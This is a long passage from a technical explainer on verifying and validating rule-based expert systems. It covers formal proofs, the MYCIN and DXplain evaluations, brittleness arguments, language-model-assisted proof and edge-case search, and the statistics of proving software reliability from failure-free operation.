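Tests cover only the cases that someone runs, while formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds in every case the model allows. Rushby and Crow describe three kinds of property that suit rule bases. An invariant must always be true. A transition property limits what may change in a single step. For example, it might require that the program never declare a side good before testing it. Termination means that the rules eventually stop firing.

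One invariant for the boiler room is "the controller has not ordered the fans on if their motor can spark". To prove it, we must show that it is true at the start and that, if it is true before a rule fires, it is still true afterwards. It is true at the start because the fans have no order yet. Rule 1 only records a leak, rule 3 holds the fans off and rule 4 opens the vents, so these three pass. Rule 2 can turn the fans on when the motor can spark, so the proof fails there.

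Adding "AND the fan motor cannot spark" to rule 2 fixes it. All four rules now keep the invariant true, so it stays true however many times they fire and in whatever order. The hidden conflict-resolution setting can no longer make this controller start a fan that might ignite the gas.

To prove termination, engineers look for a quantity that falls with every rule firing and cannot fall forever. The boiler-room controller must settle at most three things (whether there is a leak, what the fans should do and whether to open the vents). Each firing settles one, so the rules stop after at most three firings, provided the engine does not fire a rule twice on the same facts. Trying to prove termination for the astronaut's fault handler would have exposed the infinite loop.

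A model checker automates this kind of search. It starts from every permitted set of facts, fires each rule that could fire next, and repeats this until it has found every reachable state. If a state violates the property, the checker prints the steps that led there. For the original boiler room, it would print "rule 1, then rule 2". NASA researchers used model checking on part of the Remote Agent, a program that later controlled a spacecraft. The number of states can grow as fast as the number of input combinations, so engineers often have to simplify the system first.

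A theorem prover uses logical deduction instead, and can cover infinitely many states in a single proof. A person or a program supplies the steps, and a small program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from those before it.

Rushby and Crow tried to show that the fault handler followed its procedure whichever rule the engine preferred, but could not, because its behavior depended on that preference. They also tried to adapt a standard test for whether rules produce the same result in whatever order they fire, but found that it does not work when rules have priorities or negative conditions such as "there is no leak".

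A proof depends on its assumptions. The proof for the repaired boiler room assumes that the engine runs rules as its manual describes and that someone has recorded whether the fan motor can spark. Many engines treat a missing fact as false, so if nobody entered "the motor can spark", rule 2 would start the fans even if the motor could spark. The proof also covers only the controller's orders, so it does not prevent a cleaner from switching on the fans at the wall.

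### What language models have changed

Formal proof used to take experts too long to be practical for most software, but language models have changed this. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a post from the formal methods company Galois, describes an early stage, when Anthropic's coding agent could complete many hard steps but needed an expert to direct it. By September 2026, Claude was working largely by itself. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems along the way.

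Language models sometimes produce nonsense, but this does little damage when a proof checker verifies the proofs they write. Kleppmann (2025) explained in *Prediction* that the checker rejects any invalid proof, so the model has to try again. People therefore need to trust only the checker, which is small.

In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem applied this approach to ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). They cover the compiled code that the processor executes, so they do not depend on the compiler translating the source code correctly.

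The proofs for the "verified libraries" cover only one property, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes as a normal exit, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The property holds for 239 test programs that call the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, and for a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. The proofs do not show that a library's answers are right. An inference engine is also ordinary software, so the same method could presumably show that one never crashes, but that engine would still run the original rule 2 and start the fans in a room full of gas.

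Someone still has to state the properties a rule base must satisfy about gas, fans and chlorine. The minimum competency requirements help here, because a statement such as "never send water to the town with chlorine outside these limits" is already close to a provable property. Proving it probably takes much less work than it did in 1990, though Anthropic's results concern general software and are only indirect evidence for rule bases.

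Language models can also write the rules. Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano (2026), in *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation*, gave GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, a driving goal, traffic laws and physical principles. The model listed conditions for reaching the goal, combined those that overlapped and translated them into logic. It reduced eight conditions to four for merging into heavy traffic, and eight to six for keeping a constant speed on a highway. It then judged which conditions were necessary and which sets of conditions were sufficient.

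Their design checks every new rule's form, its consistency with existing rules and its effect on safety. But they report results only for the drafting, and they leave automated solvers for detecting conflicts to future work. The language model judged what is necessary or sufficient, and its judgments lack the certainty of a proof. A stronger model would probably draft better rules, but they would need the same checks.

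### Consistent, complete and wrong

Two of the rules that Rehan and colleagues print show what such checks can miss. One states that a car does not collide if it has safe distances in front and behind and is not changing lanes, and the other that it has those distances whenever traffic is not dense. Together they imply that a car that keeps to its lane on a quiet road cannot have a collision. This is false, since the car could hit a truck stopped around a bend. But the two rules do not contradict each other, and a theorem prover would accept the deduction as valid.

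A rule base can therefore be consistent, cover all of its stated inputs and provably match its specification, and still contain wrong knowledge. People write the specification, and they may share the mistake in the rules. Proof can make the mistake harder to notice if managers take "verified" to mean "right".

The astronaut's fault handler had a problem of this kind, in addition to its programming errors. When a side failed in normal mode, the procedure was to test that side's backup mode first, on the assumption that it might well work. From the unit's technical documents, Rushby and Crow concluded that the side would almost certainly fail in backup mode too, and that the test could fire the wrong thrusters while the astronaut was flying. They thought it safer to switch to the other side at once and try the failed side only if the other side failed too. The program would still have tested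 the failed side first even if engineers had removed every anomaly, fixed the firing order and proved that the program followed its procedure exactly.

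## Testing the system's judgement and finding the cases its rules miss

Validation is meant to catch mistakes like the one in the astronaut's procedure. It checks whether a system does what is needed in its real setting, regardless of what its specification says. For an expert system, this mostly means giving the program cases and judging its answers. *Expert system verification and validation* (O'Keefe and O'Leary, 1993) describes test cases as the dominant method among developers.

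### Choosing the cases

A system's accuracy score depends on the cases used to test it. O'Keefe and O'Leary warn that a figure such as "95% perfect" may mean nothing, and give the example of a program that predicts which firms will go bankrupt. Only about 2 to 5 percent of US firms went bankrupt in a given year. If 40 firms in 1,000 fail, a program that predicts every firm will survive is right 96 percent of the time but misses every bankruptcy. Testing a system at a water works presents the same problem, because the water is safe on almost every reading.

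The obvious remedy is to include a much higher proportion of dangerous cases than occurs in service and to score them separately. This makes the test better at finding faults, but its overall score no longer estimates how often the system will fail in use. The medical comparisons below all used deliberately difficult cases.

Agreement with an expert can also be due to luck. In an example from O'Keefe and O'Leary, a program and an expert each sort 20 cases into categories A, B and C, and they agree on 65 percent. Both use A for 65 percent of the cases, so if they chose at random in those proportions, they would both pick A about 42 percent of the time (0.65 × 0.65). Adding the chance agreement on B and C gives 48.75 percent. The kappa statistic measures agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In this example kappa is (0.65 − 0.4875)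 / (1 − 0.4875) = 0.32, which could still be due to luck because there are only 20 cases.

Old records are a convenient source of test cases, but the expert's actions may have affected the outcomes. If a bank withdrew its support because an expert predicted trouble for a firm, the firm's later trouble does not show that the prediction was right. If an operator stops the pumps and no flood follows, the record doesn't show whether stopping them was necessary. Developers can invent cases instead, though they may be tempted to pick ones that suit the system. For control systems, they often connect the rule base to a simulation, but good performance there does not guarantee good performance in the real plant.

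### MYCIN against the specialists

An expert's answer is the natural standard for judging a system's answer, but experts make mistakes. One of the 1993 survey's two authors helped develop a program for selecting personnel, and in some test cases the program was right and the expert had missed or misread something. Developers can instead ask outside experts to rate the program's answers alongside those of human specialists, without telling them which is which. Judges who know that an answer came from a computer may expect too little of it or, more often, too much.

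The best evidence that MYCIN matched Stanford's specialists comes from *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), which tested the program on meningitis, an infection around the brain for which doctors often have to choose drugs before they know the cause. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult past cases from a county hospital, including at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment the patients had actually received was the tenth prescription for each case. Eight specialists from other institutions, who did not know that one prescriber was a program, then rated all 100 prescriptions as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative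 or not acceptable.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which most judges found the treatment acceptable, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 7 | 0 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 | 1 | 3 |

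MYCIN scored highest, with 65 percent of its ratings acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5 percent for the faculty. It beat the best specialist by only 2 ratings in 80, which suggests that it did about as well as the specialists on this task.

The last column instead judges prescribers by whether their drugs would have worked against the organism that doctors eventually identified. This changes the ranking, since the lowest-rated faculty specialist never missed a treatable organism and the highest-rated specialist missed one. But a doctor can do well by this standard by giving every patient several drugs. The hospital's own doctors gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

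Some of the "unacceptable" ratings MYCIN received reflect disagreement among the judges. In one case, MYCIN and four of the judges prescribed penicillin. The other four would have added a second drug until the laboratory identified the organism, and they rated penicillin alone as unacceptable.

### Turning disagreement into a score

Knauf, Philippow and colleagues (2000), in *Towards Validation of Rule-Based Systems*, proposed a method that weighs such disagreements and uses the result to repair the rules. A program works out which inputs affect which outputs, and the input values at which an output may change. From this it builds a nearly exhaustive set of test cases and cuts it down to a manageable number. The experts and the system solve these cases. The organizers then remove the names and shuffle the answers, and each expert rates every answer and states how certain they are of each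 rating.

The method also estimates each expert's competence on each case. It considers whether the expert admitted not knowing the answer, gave low marks to his or her own answer on seeing it again among the others, and seemed certain when rating. It also takes into account how the other experts rated that answer. All the quantities run from 0 to 1, and the validity of the system's answer is a weighted average:

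validity = sum of (competence × certainty × rating) / sum of (competence × certainty)

Suppose three experts rate a water works' decision to keep pumping. Two, with competence scores of 0.9 and 0.5, give it 1 with full certainty. The third, with a competence score of 0.6, gives it 0 with a certainty of 0.5. The validity is (0.9 + 0.5 + 0) / (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.3) = 0.82, while the plain average of the ratings is 0.67.

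A rule's validity is the average validity of the cases in which the system used it. If a rule gives a final answer and the experts rated some other answer higher in those cases, Knauf and colleagues call the rule "guilty". If the experts rated the same answer best in all of the rule's cases, that answer replaces the rule's conclusion. Otherwise, the method splits the rule into several narrower ones, each with the best-rated answer for its cases. Testing can then start again.

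This makes good use of a panel, but the weighting could produce wrong results in unusual cases. If only the third expert noticed that a sensor had frozen, the others would probably mark that expert's answer down, and the method would give the one correct opinion less weight. Knauf and colleagues also assume that the panel as a whole knows every right answer. The generated cases vary only the system's existing inputs, so none can involve a chemical that the works does not measure.

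### Diagnostic programs in 1994 and 2025

*Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems* (1994) compared DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR on 105 difficult cases that ten expert clinicians had prepared from real patients. Each program produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 52 to 71 percent across the programs, and the average proportion of relevant ones ranged from 19 to 37 percent. On average, the programs suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses that the experts considered reasonable, but each added about two relevant diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of. The paper recommended the programs for physicians who can use the relevant suggestions and ignore the rest.

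DXplain is still in use and now links more than 2,680 diseases to over 6,100 findings. Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025), in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, compared it with two language models, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, on 36 difficult cases. The team works at the hospital laboratory that develops DXplain, but had never used these cases to build it. The cases had also apparently never been published, so the language models are unlikely to have trained on them. Each system listed 25 diagnoses.

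| Correct diagnosis | DXplain | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the 25, without laboratory results | 20 of 36 (56%) | 15 of 36 (42%) | 14 of 36 (39%) |
| Among the 25, with laboratory results | 26 of 36 (72%) | 23 of 36 (64%) | 21 of 36 (58%) |
| In the top five, with laboratory results | 14 of 36 (39%) | 13 of 36 (36%) | 8 of 36 (22%) |

None of the differences was statistically significant. DXplain also had more human help than the language models, which read the case as written. Six doctors first marked the findings for DXplain, and two members of the team translated them into its vocabulary. An unattended program would have to do this work itself.

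The language models date from March 2024, so DXplain probably no longer leads. Researchers at Mass General Brigham later tested 21 language models on other cases, and every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90 percent of the time when it had all the relevant information. The models did poorly at earlier steps, such as listing possible diagnoses to test, and the researchers did not consider them ready for unsupervised clinical use.

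In the 2025 comparison, the systems often missed different cases. Across all versions of the test, DXplain listed the correct diagnosis in 27 of the 36 cases, and at least one language model listed it in 6 of the other 9. Together they covered 33 cases, but a doctor would have had to read up to 75 suggestions.

### From a list to an action

A doctor who reads a list of 25 diagnoses can discard the 24 wrong ones with little effort, but a program that acts alone has to choose one. When DXplain was given laboratory results, it put the correct diagnosis in its top five in 14 of 36 cases. If it had treated patients based on its first choice, it would have treated at least 22 of them for the wrong illness.

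That is about 6,100 failures per 10,000 cases, while the rule base at the unattended water works was allowed to fail at most 5 times in 10,000 demands. The comparison is harsh, because these were hard cases and nobody designed DXplain to act alone. But even if only 1 percent of patients were this difficult and the program made no mistakes with the rest, it would still fail 61 times in 10,000, about 12 times the limit. MYCIN missed no treatable organisms in ten cases, but that is far too few cases to establish a failure rate as low as 5 in 10,000.

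The same program can be valuable as an adviser. Feldman and colleagues describe an earlier study of the same 36 cases in which students, residents and senior physicians consulted one of two diagnostic programs. They listed the correct diagnosis more often after using the program, and the students improved most.

### The brittleness argument

Critics have a general reason to expect failures in unusual cases. They argue that expert systems are brittle, meaning that they tend to fail abruptly, often without warning, on cases outside their stored knowledge. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

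1. Experts cannot state everything they know.
2. A complex environment produces cases that nobody listed.
3. The system does not recognize these cases as unfamiliar.
4. Therefore, it will sometimes act wrongly and with full confidence.

In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, argued that novices follow rules, but experts usually see what to do because a situation resembles earlier ones. In their view, experts who are asked for their rules fall back on the ones they learned as beginners. A program built from those rules should therefore be competent but fall short of the experts.

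David Parnas, a software engineer, made a related criticism when he resigned from a panel advising the US government on computing for its proposed missile defense. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), he rejected the hope that rule-based programs could solve the project's software problems. He wrote that the rules people obtain by studying experts are "inconsistent, incomplete, and inaccurate". Builders then add a rule whenever they find a case the existing rules miss, which in his view usually makes the program's behavior hard to predict. No one could test a missile defense realistically before the first attack, so its builders would have had little chance to discover the missing cases.

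Parnas's criticism is strongest where failures are rare but unacceptable. XCON grew much as he described and still became useful, because it handled a steady supply of orders and its mistakes did limited damage.

MYCIN's result counts against a strong version of the Dreyfus argument, since a program built from explicit rules matched specialists on difficult cases. Its builders used published cases and hundreds of hospital records as well as what experts told them. However, everyone in that test worked from written summaries, in which a person had already noticed and recorded the signs. Noticing them may be the hardest part of the skill to put into rules.

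In a hybrid system, builders can leave interpreting images to a neural network trained on examples that experts have labeled, which may pick out signs the experts cannot describe. But people can't read a network's knowledge as they can read a rule, so a proof about the rules no longer covers the whole system. The network may also be wrong about images unlike those it was trained on.

### Cases nobody listed

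Even an expert who could put everything into words could not list every exception to a rule. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called this the qualification problem. His example in *Circumscription* (1980) was crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat must not leak, the oars must be present and unbroken, and one can keep adding conditions. At the water works, the rule "IF the tank is low, THEN start the pump" needs exceptions for a hot motor, a burst pipe and a diver inspecting the intake. Programmers can write the rule as a default that applies unless the system finds a recorded exception, but this does not protect against exceptions that nobody has recorded.

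An accident at Warsaw airport on 14 September 1993 shows that even simple logic can fail in a case its designers did not foresee. The braking logic of the Lufthansa Airbus A320 involved was a short, fixed set of conditions, not an expert system, so the accident provides little evidence about heuristic rules or inference engines.

Spoilers are panels on the wings that reduce lift and increase drag. Opening them fully just before landing is dangerous, so the logic first had to confirm that the airplane was on the ground, using signs such as weight on both main landing gear legs and spinning wheels. The crew expected a crosswind and landed fast, with one wing low, but the wind had become a tailwind. One leg touched down about nine seconds before the other. The wings were still carrying much of the weight, and water on the runway kept the wheels from spinning up, so the spoilers and brakes came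 on too late. The airplane ran off the end of the runway, and two people died.

Harper argued in *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications* that the logic had no design flaw, because braking while the weight was uneven might have sent the airplane off the side of the runway, and the crew could perhaps have taken off again instead of stopping. This defense is more convincing for the brakes than for the spoilers. Opening the spoilers would have reduced the lift and pressed the wheels onto the runway, which the logic required before it would open them. The logic behaved as specified. Its designers had used weight and wheel speed as signs that the airplane was on the ground, and both were missing when it first touched down at Warsaw. The pilots could not override the logic, so this decision was effectively unattended even with two people in the cockpit.

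Engineers can reduce the cases the rules miss by restricting the environment. Harper describes early mobile robots that could stack simple blocks in rooms with plain walls. Outdoors, among everyday objects, they stood still or blundered into things. Restriction makes a system less useful, and someone still has to notice when conditions go outside the limits. Harper writes that air traffic controllers had misinformed the Warsaw crew about the wind, and that the airplane landed faster than its certified maximum.

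Another option is to reason from a model of the process. At the water works, the water flowing in minus the water flowing out should equal the change in the tank. If 100 cubic meters enter, 80 leave and the tank gains only 5, then 15 are missing, and the system can detect the loss without a rule about burst pipes. Such a model takes work to build, and engineers have to update it whenever the plant changes. It also helps only with what it describes, so a water balance would look normal if the river carried a pesticide into the tank.

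### Failing without noticing

A human expert may sense that a case is strange before knowing what is wrong, but an ordinary expert system applies whichever rules match. Builders can add rules that detect unfamiliar input, such as a reading outside its usual range.

Feldman and colleagues' explanation of DXplain's nine misses suggests that such rules could catch some of them but probably not all. All 36 correct diagnoses were in the knowledge base. In several cases, vague findings such as fever and anemia fitted many diseases weakly, and the program ranked common diseases above the rare one the patient had. A detector could flag these cases because no diagnosis stands out. But in a case of aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the main artery, the patient had had chest pain for three weeks, and the knowledge base counted this too heavily against the correct diagnosis. A detector would probably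 have missed this error because nothing in the input was unfamiliar.

Detectors also raise false alarms. Suppose the water works stops its pumps if any of 20 readings falls outside the range that covers 99 percent of its past values. If the readings vary independently, at least one will be outside its range in 18 percent of checks on an ordinary day (1 − 0.99²⁰). Widening the ranges to cover 99.99 percent reduces this to 0.2 percent but misses more unusual cases. Neither setting catches abnormal combinations of normal values, such as a strong flow from a pump that is drawing no power. Stopping also helps only if the system can reach a safe state.

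None of these replies refutes the brittleness argument, but the argument shows only that a system will sometimes fail, not how often. It also applies in part to human operators, who meet situations that nobody prepared them for. How often cases the rules miss occur, and how many of them end in harm, depend on the system and its environment.

### Searching for the missing cases

Before the system goes into service, developers can look for cases its rules miss. Changing a few known cases one input at a time is easy, but O'Keefe and O'Leary note that it is unlikely to cover much of the range of possible cases. Generating cases at random covers more but finds rare failures only by chance. Evolutionary algorithms make random changes to cases and keep the ones the system handles worst, but they take a lot of work to set up.

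*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes using language models to look for edge cases, which are rare situations near the limits of a system's operating conditions. The system tested was a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles around a circular room in order, without hitting obstacles. Its controller had learned by trial and error and was not an expert system, but the search needs only the results of each run, so developers could also use it on a rule base connected to a simulator.

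One language model read descriptions of the room, the robot and its safety requirements, and proposed layouts of obstacles and tiles. A second model criticized each layout, and the first revised it. The simulator then ran the layout 50 times. If the robot succeeded in 45 or fewer runs, had more than 24 collisions or reached less than three-quarters of the tiles on average, the first model proposed similar layouts. Otherwise, it had to propose a layout unlike its recent ones. The whole process ran on a laptop.

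The team generated 512 layouts in this way and 512 with each of two random generators. The robot failed more often and hit more obstacles in the language models' layouts than in the random ones. The lowest-scoring layout had a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point. In 50 runs there, the robot had 89 collisions and ran out of time in 15 runs.

Some of the difference may be due to crowding. The language models usually used the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, and sometimes exceeded the limit on obstacles, while the random generators varied both numbers. A test against equally crowded random layouts would show how much of the difference came from the models' arrangements. The models' layouts also covered less of the room and often repeated patterns such as circles and lines. One random layout produced a very bad result by chance, and Hodge and colleagues see the two methods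 as complementary.

The models could only arrange obstacles and tiles in a fixed format, so they could not propose a wet floor or a person walking through the room. For the water works, developers could ask a language model to describe in ordinary words what the rules and the simulator leave out, then add it to the simulator. The strongest current models are far more capable than the two small ones in this experiment, so they might well identify hazards that a panel of engineers would miss.

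Experts would still have to decide on the right action in each new case. Any rule they add may conflict with existing rules, so developers need to recheck the rule base and rerun the earlier cases. Hodge and colleagues have no absolute measure of how much of the range their search covers. If the search stops finding failures, there may be few left, or the models may keep proposing similar layouts.

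## How much failure-free operation is needed as proof

When a search stops finding failures, developers still don't know how often the system fails. They can partly find out by running it on enough realistic demands. Suppose a rule base fails on each demand with probability p, independently of the others. It handles n demands in a row correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 10, ten correct responses in a row happen 35 percent of the time, so they prove very little. Twenty-nine in a row happen less than 5 percent of the time.

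Engineers often ask for 95 percent confidence. This means that a system whose failure probability is right at the limit, p, would complete n trials without failure at most 5 percent of the time, so n must satisfy (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n must be at least about 3/p. For 99 percent confidence, it must be at least about 4.6/p. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates both figures for the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508.

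One failure doesn't rule out the claim, but the test then needs more demands to support it. The failure could occur on any of the n demands, so the condition becomes (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05, and n rises to about 4.7/p.

The water works has about 20 demands a year. Its rule base may fail on 5 in 10,000 of them if it runs unattended, or 5 in 1,000 with an independent operator.

| Limit | Record | Demands needed | Time at one site | Time at 100 sites |
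|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 10,000 | No failures, 95% confidence | 6,000 | 300 years | 3 years |
| 5 in 10,000 | One failure, 95% confidence | 9,500 | 475 years | 4.7 years |
| 5 in 10,000 | No failures, 99% confidence | 9,200 | 460 years | 4.6 years |
| 5 in 1,000 | No failures, 95% confidence | 600 | 30 years | 4 months |
| 5 in 1,000 | One failure, 95% confidence | 950 | 47 years | 6 months |

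A system whose failure probability is below the limit can still fail the test. If its true failure probability is half the limit, it has only a 22 percent chance of handling 6,000 demands without a failure. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74 percent. Builders therefore need a failure probability far below the limit to have a good chance of proving that they met it.

### When sites can share a record

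Pooling data from 100 sites cuts the operating time needed from three centuries to three years, but only if the sites have the same rules, engine settings and mix of demands. The demands must also be independent. If one storm muddies the rivers at 50 sites, that counts as closer to one demand than to 50.

Suppose that 99 of the sites draw water from clear lakes, where the rules never fail, and one draws from a tidal river, where they fail once in 100 demands. The average failure rate is 1 in 10,000, well within the limit. A pooled record of 6,000 demands includes only 60 from the river, so it has a 55 percent chance of showing no failures (0.99⁶⁰). The people who drink the river water would then depend on rules that fail 20 times as often as the owners can tolerate. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, points out that the same operating system can perform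 very differently at two sites.

### Running the demands in a simulator

If a simulated demand takes one minute, 6,000 of them take 100 hours, so modest targets are testable. Littlewood reports that engineers tested the reactor protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, with about 46,000 demands, the number needed for 99 percent confidence in a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 demands.

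*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that many small embedded programs can go through millions of automated tests. Ashmore's team at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, and checking the answers took most of the time. At that rate, a 32-core machine could try all 134 million inputs of a small control algorithm within a day. If the output depends only on those inputs, and the checker is right, no statistics are needed. The boiler-room controller is small enough to test this way, but a rule base with 60 yes-or-no inputs is far too large.

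For anything larger, the simulated demands must occur in the same proportions as real ones. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, uses the same stopping rule as the water works but counts kilometres instead of demands. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) adds that the test drives must sufficiently cover both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Testers cannot list the unknown scenarios and check a route against them, so the claim that the drives cover them rests on argument.

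Testers can instead concentrate on high-risk scenarios. This finds failures more efficiently but doesn't establish when to stop testing or how much risk remains. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) uses simple probability models to compare the two approaches for self-driving cars, and shows that neither is always better. The simulator may also be inaccurate. The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists the "reality gap" between models, simulations and physical systems as a major obstacle. If the engineers who wrote the water works' rules also built its simulator, and never thought of pesticide in the river, 6,000 failure-free demands are no evidence of how the system would handle pesticide.

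### Where testing runs out

The limit for catastrophic failures of airliners is one in a billion per flight hour, so the 3/p rule requires three billion failure-free flight hours. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a century to accumulate them.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued that no statistical method avoids this problem. Their example was a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour mission, which would run for ten billion hours on average, or about 1.1 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years. They accepted that faster-than-real-time testing helps with systems that receive one input a day, but a flight control computer handles ten or more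 a second.

Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by a Bayesian argument, which starts from a belief about p and updates it as results come in. If the assessor starts by treating every value of p as equally likely, then after n demands without failure, the chance of getting through m more is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which is about one half when m equals n. For continuous operation, Littlewood says that a system that has run for some number of hours without failure has an even chance of surviving the same number again. After thirty years without failure at the water works, there would still be an even chance of a failure in the next thirty.

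Extrapolating from a program's debugging history can also require impractically long testing. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the improvement after each repair and extends it to the current version. Butler and Finelli applied one to a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as its developers removed six bugs. According to the curve, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the mission target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. The corresponding times for five other programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

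Debugging also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In Littlewood's example of a command and control system, total test time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each appear only about once in 5,000 years. The latest repair may also have added a new fault, which a curve fitted to earlier failures can't reveal.

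The other hope was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority's output. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two fail together about three times in a trillion. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Littlewood's explanation is that programmers tend to make similar mistakes and some inputs are hard for everybody. Two rule bases drawn from the same experts would probably have the same gaps too.

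Experiments can't justify assuming that software versions fail independently when failure rates are very low. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours, with two failing together once in 100,000 hours. A one-year test would most likely show no joint failure. An assessor who then assumed independence would predict three joint failures in 100 million hours, when the true rate is more than 300 times higher. Butler and Finelli call this a "terrible bind" because society wants computers in life-critical jobs, but no feasible experiment can show that they meet the reliability targets.

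Their argument is convincing for targets around one in a billion. It doesn't show that such reliability is unattainable, and Littlewood notes that some systems have achieved very high reliability in service. The argument also doesn't rule out testing the water works.

### Confidence from before the test

The test can be shorter if the assessor already has good reason to trust the rule base, such as a proof, careful development or experience with similar systems. But Littlewood warned against inferring a failure rate from the quality of the development process. Good practice is necessary, but he knew of no evidence that it is sufficient, and projects that follow the same process produce software of varying reliability.

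Conservative Bayesian inference is a way of using such evidence without claiming too much. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation assumes the least favorable probabilities that fit them. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent confident that the water works' rule base fails at most once in 10,000 demands, and has no further opinion. The least favorable case puts that 90 percent at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10 percent just above the limit of 5 in 10,000. After n clean demands, the confidence that the rule base meets the limit is at least:

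0.9 × (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ / [0.9 × (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − 0.0005)ⁿ]

This reaches 95 percent after about 1,870 demands, less than a third of the 6,000 that the simple rule requires. The reduction comes entirely from the starting belief. An assessor who began at 50 percent would need about 7,360 demands, more than under the simple rule. An assessor who was 90 percent confident only that the rule base met the limit itself would stay at 90 percent however long the test lasted. In the least favorable case, the system either barely meets the limit or barely misses it, and no test can tell which.

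*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows that ordinary Bayesian calculations can hide how much their results depend on the starting belief. An assessor who treats all values of p as equally likely needs 4,602 failure-free demands to be 99 percent sure that the next 46 will also be failure-free. Salako and Muhammad kept only part of that belief, the probabilities that p lies in each of three ranges, and assumed the worst about everything else. The requirement rose to between 39,000 and 47,000 demands, depending on where they set the boundaries between the ranges.

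Under this method, a single failure during the test greatly increases the number of demands required. If the assessor assumes that no system of this kind fails less than once in a million demands, the number rises from 1,870 to about 14,000. In the least favorable case, a good rule base would almost never fail, so a failure is strong evidence that the rule base is a bad one.

The log should also record how the system failed. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a monitor in a self-driving car that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. When the log recorded only "one failure", an assessor could regain 95 percent confidence after enough failure-free operation. When it also recorded the type of failure, an assessor with the same starting beliefs lost all confidence, and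 no amount of failure-free operation could restore it. The starting beliefs set a minimum for the total failure probability but not for each type, so they allowed for a good monitor that almost never fails in the way observed. Once the assessor could justify a minimum for each type, confidence could recover. Zero is an extreme result, but the comparison shows that a less detailed log can lead an assessor to claim more confidence than the full evidence supports.

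### Asking less of the rule base

Owners can also lower the target. If the water works' separate shut-off failed once in 1,000 demands instead of once in 100, the rule base could fail ten times as often, and 600 demands without a failure would be enough. The owners would then have to prove that the shut-off is that reliable, but it is a much simpler device.

At Sizewell B, a hard-wired system backs up about 100,000 lines of protection software. Experts weighing the evidence for the software accepted a figure of one failure in 1,000 demands, but not the original target of one in 10,000. A review of the plant's overall safety case found that one in 1,000 was enough.

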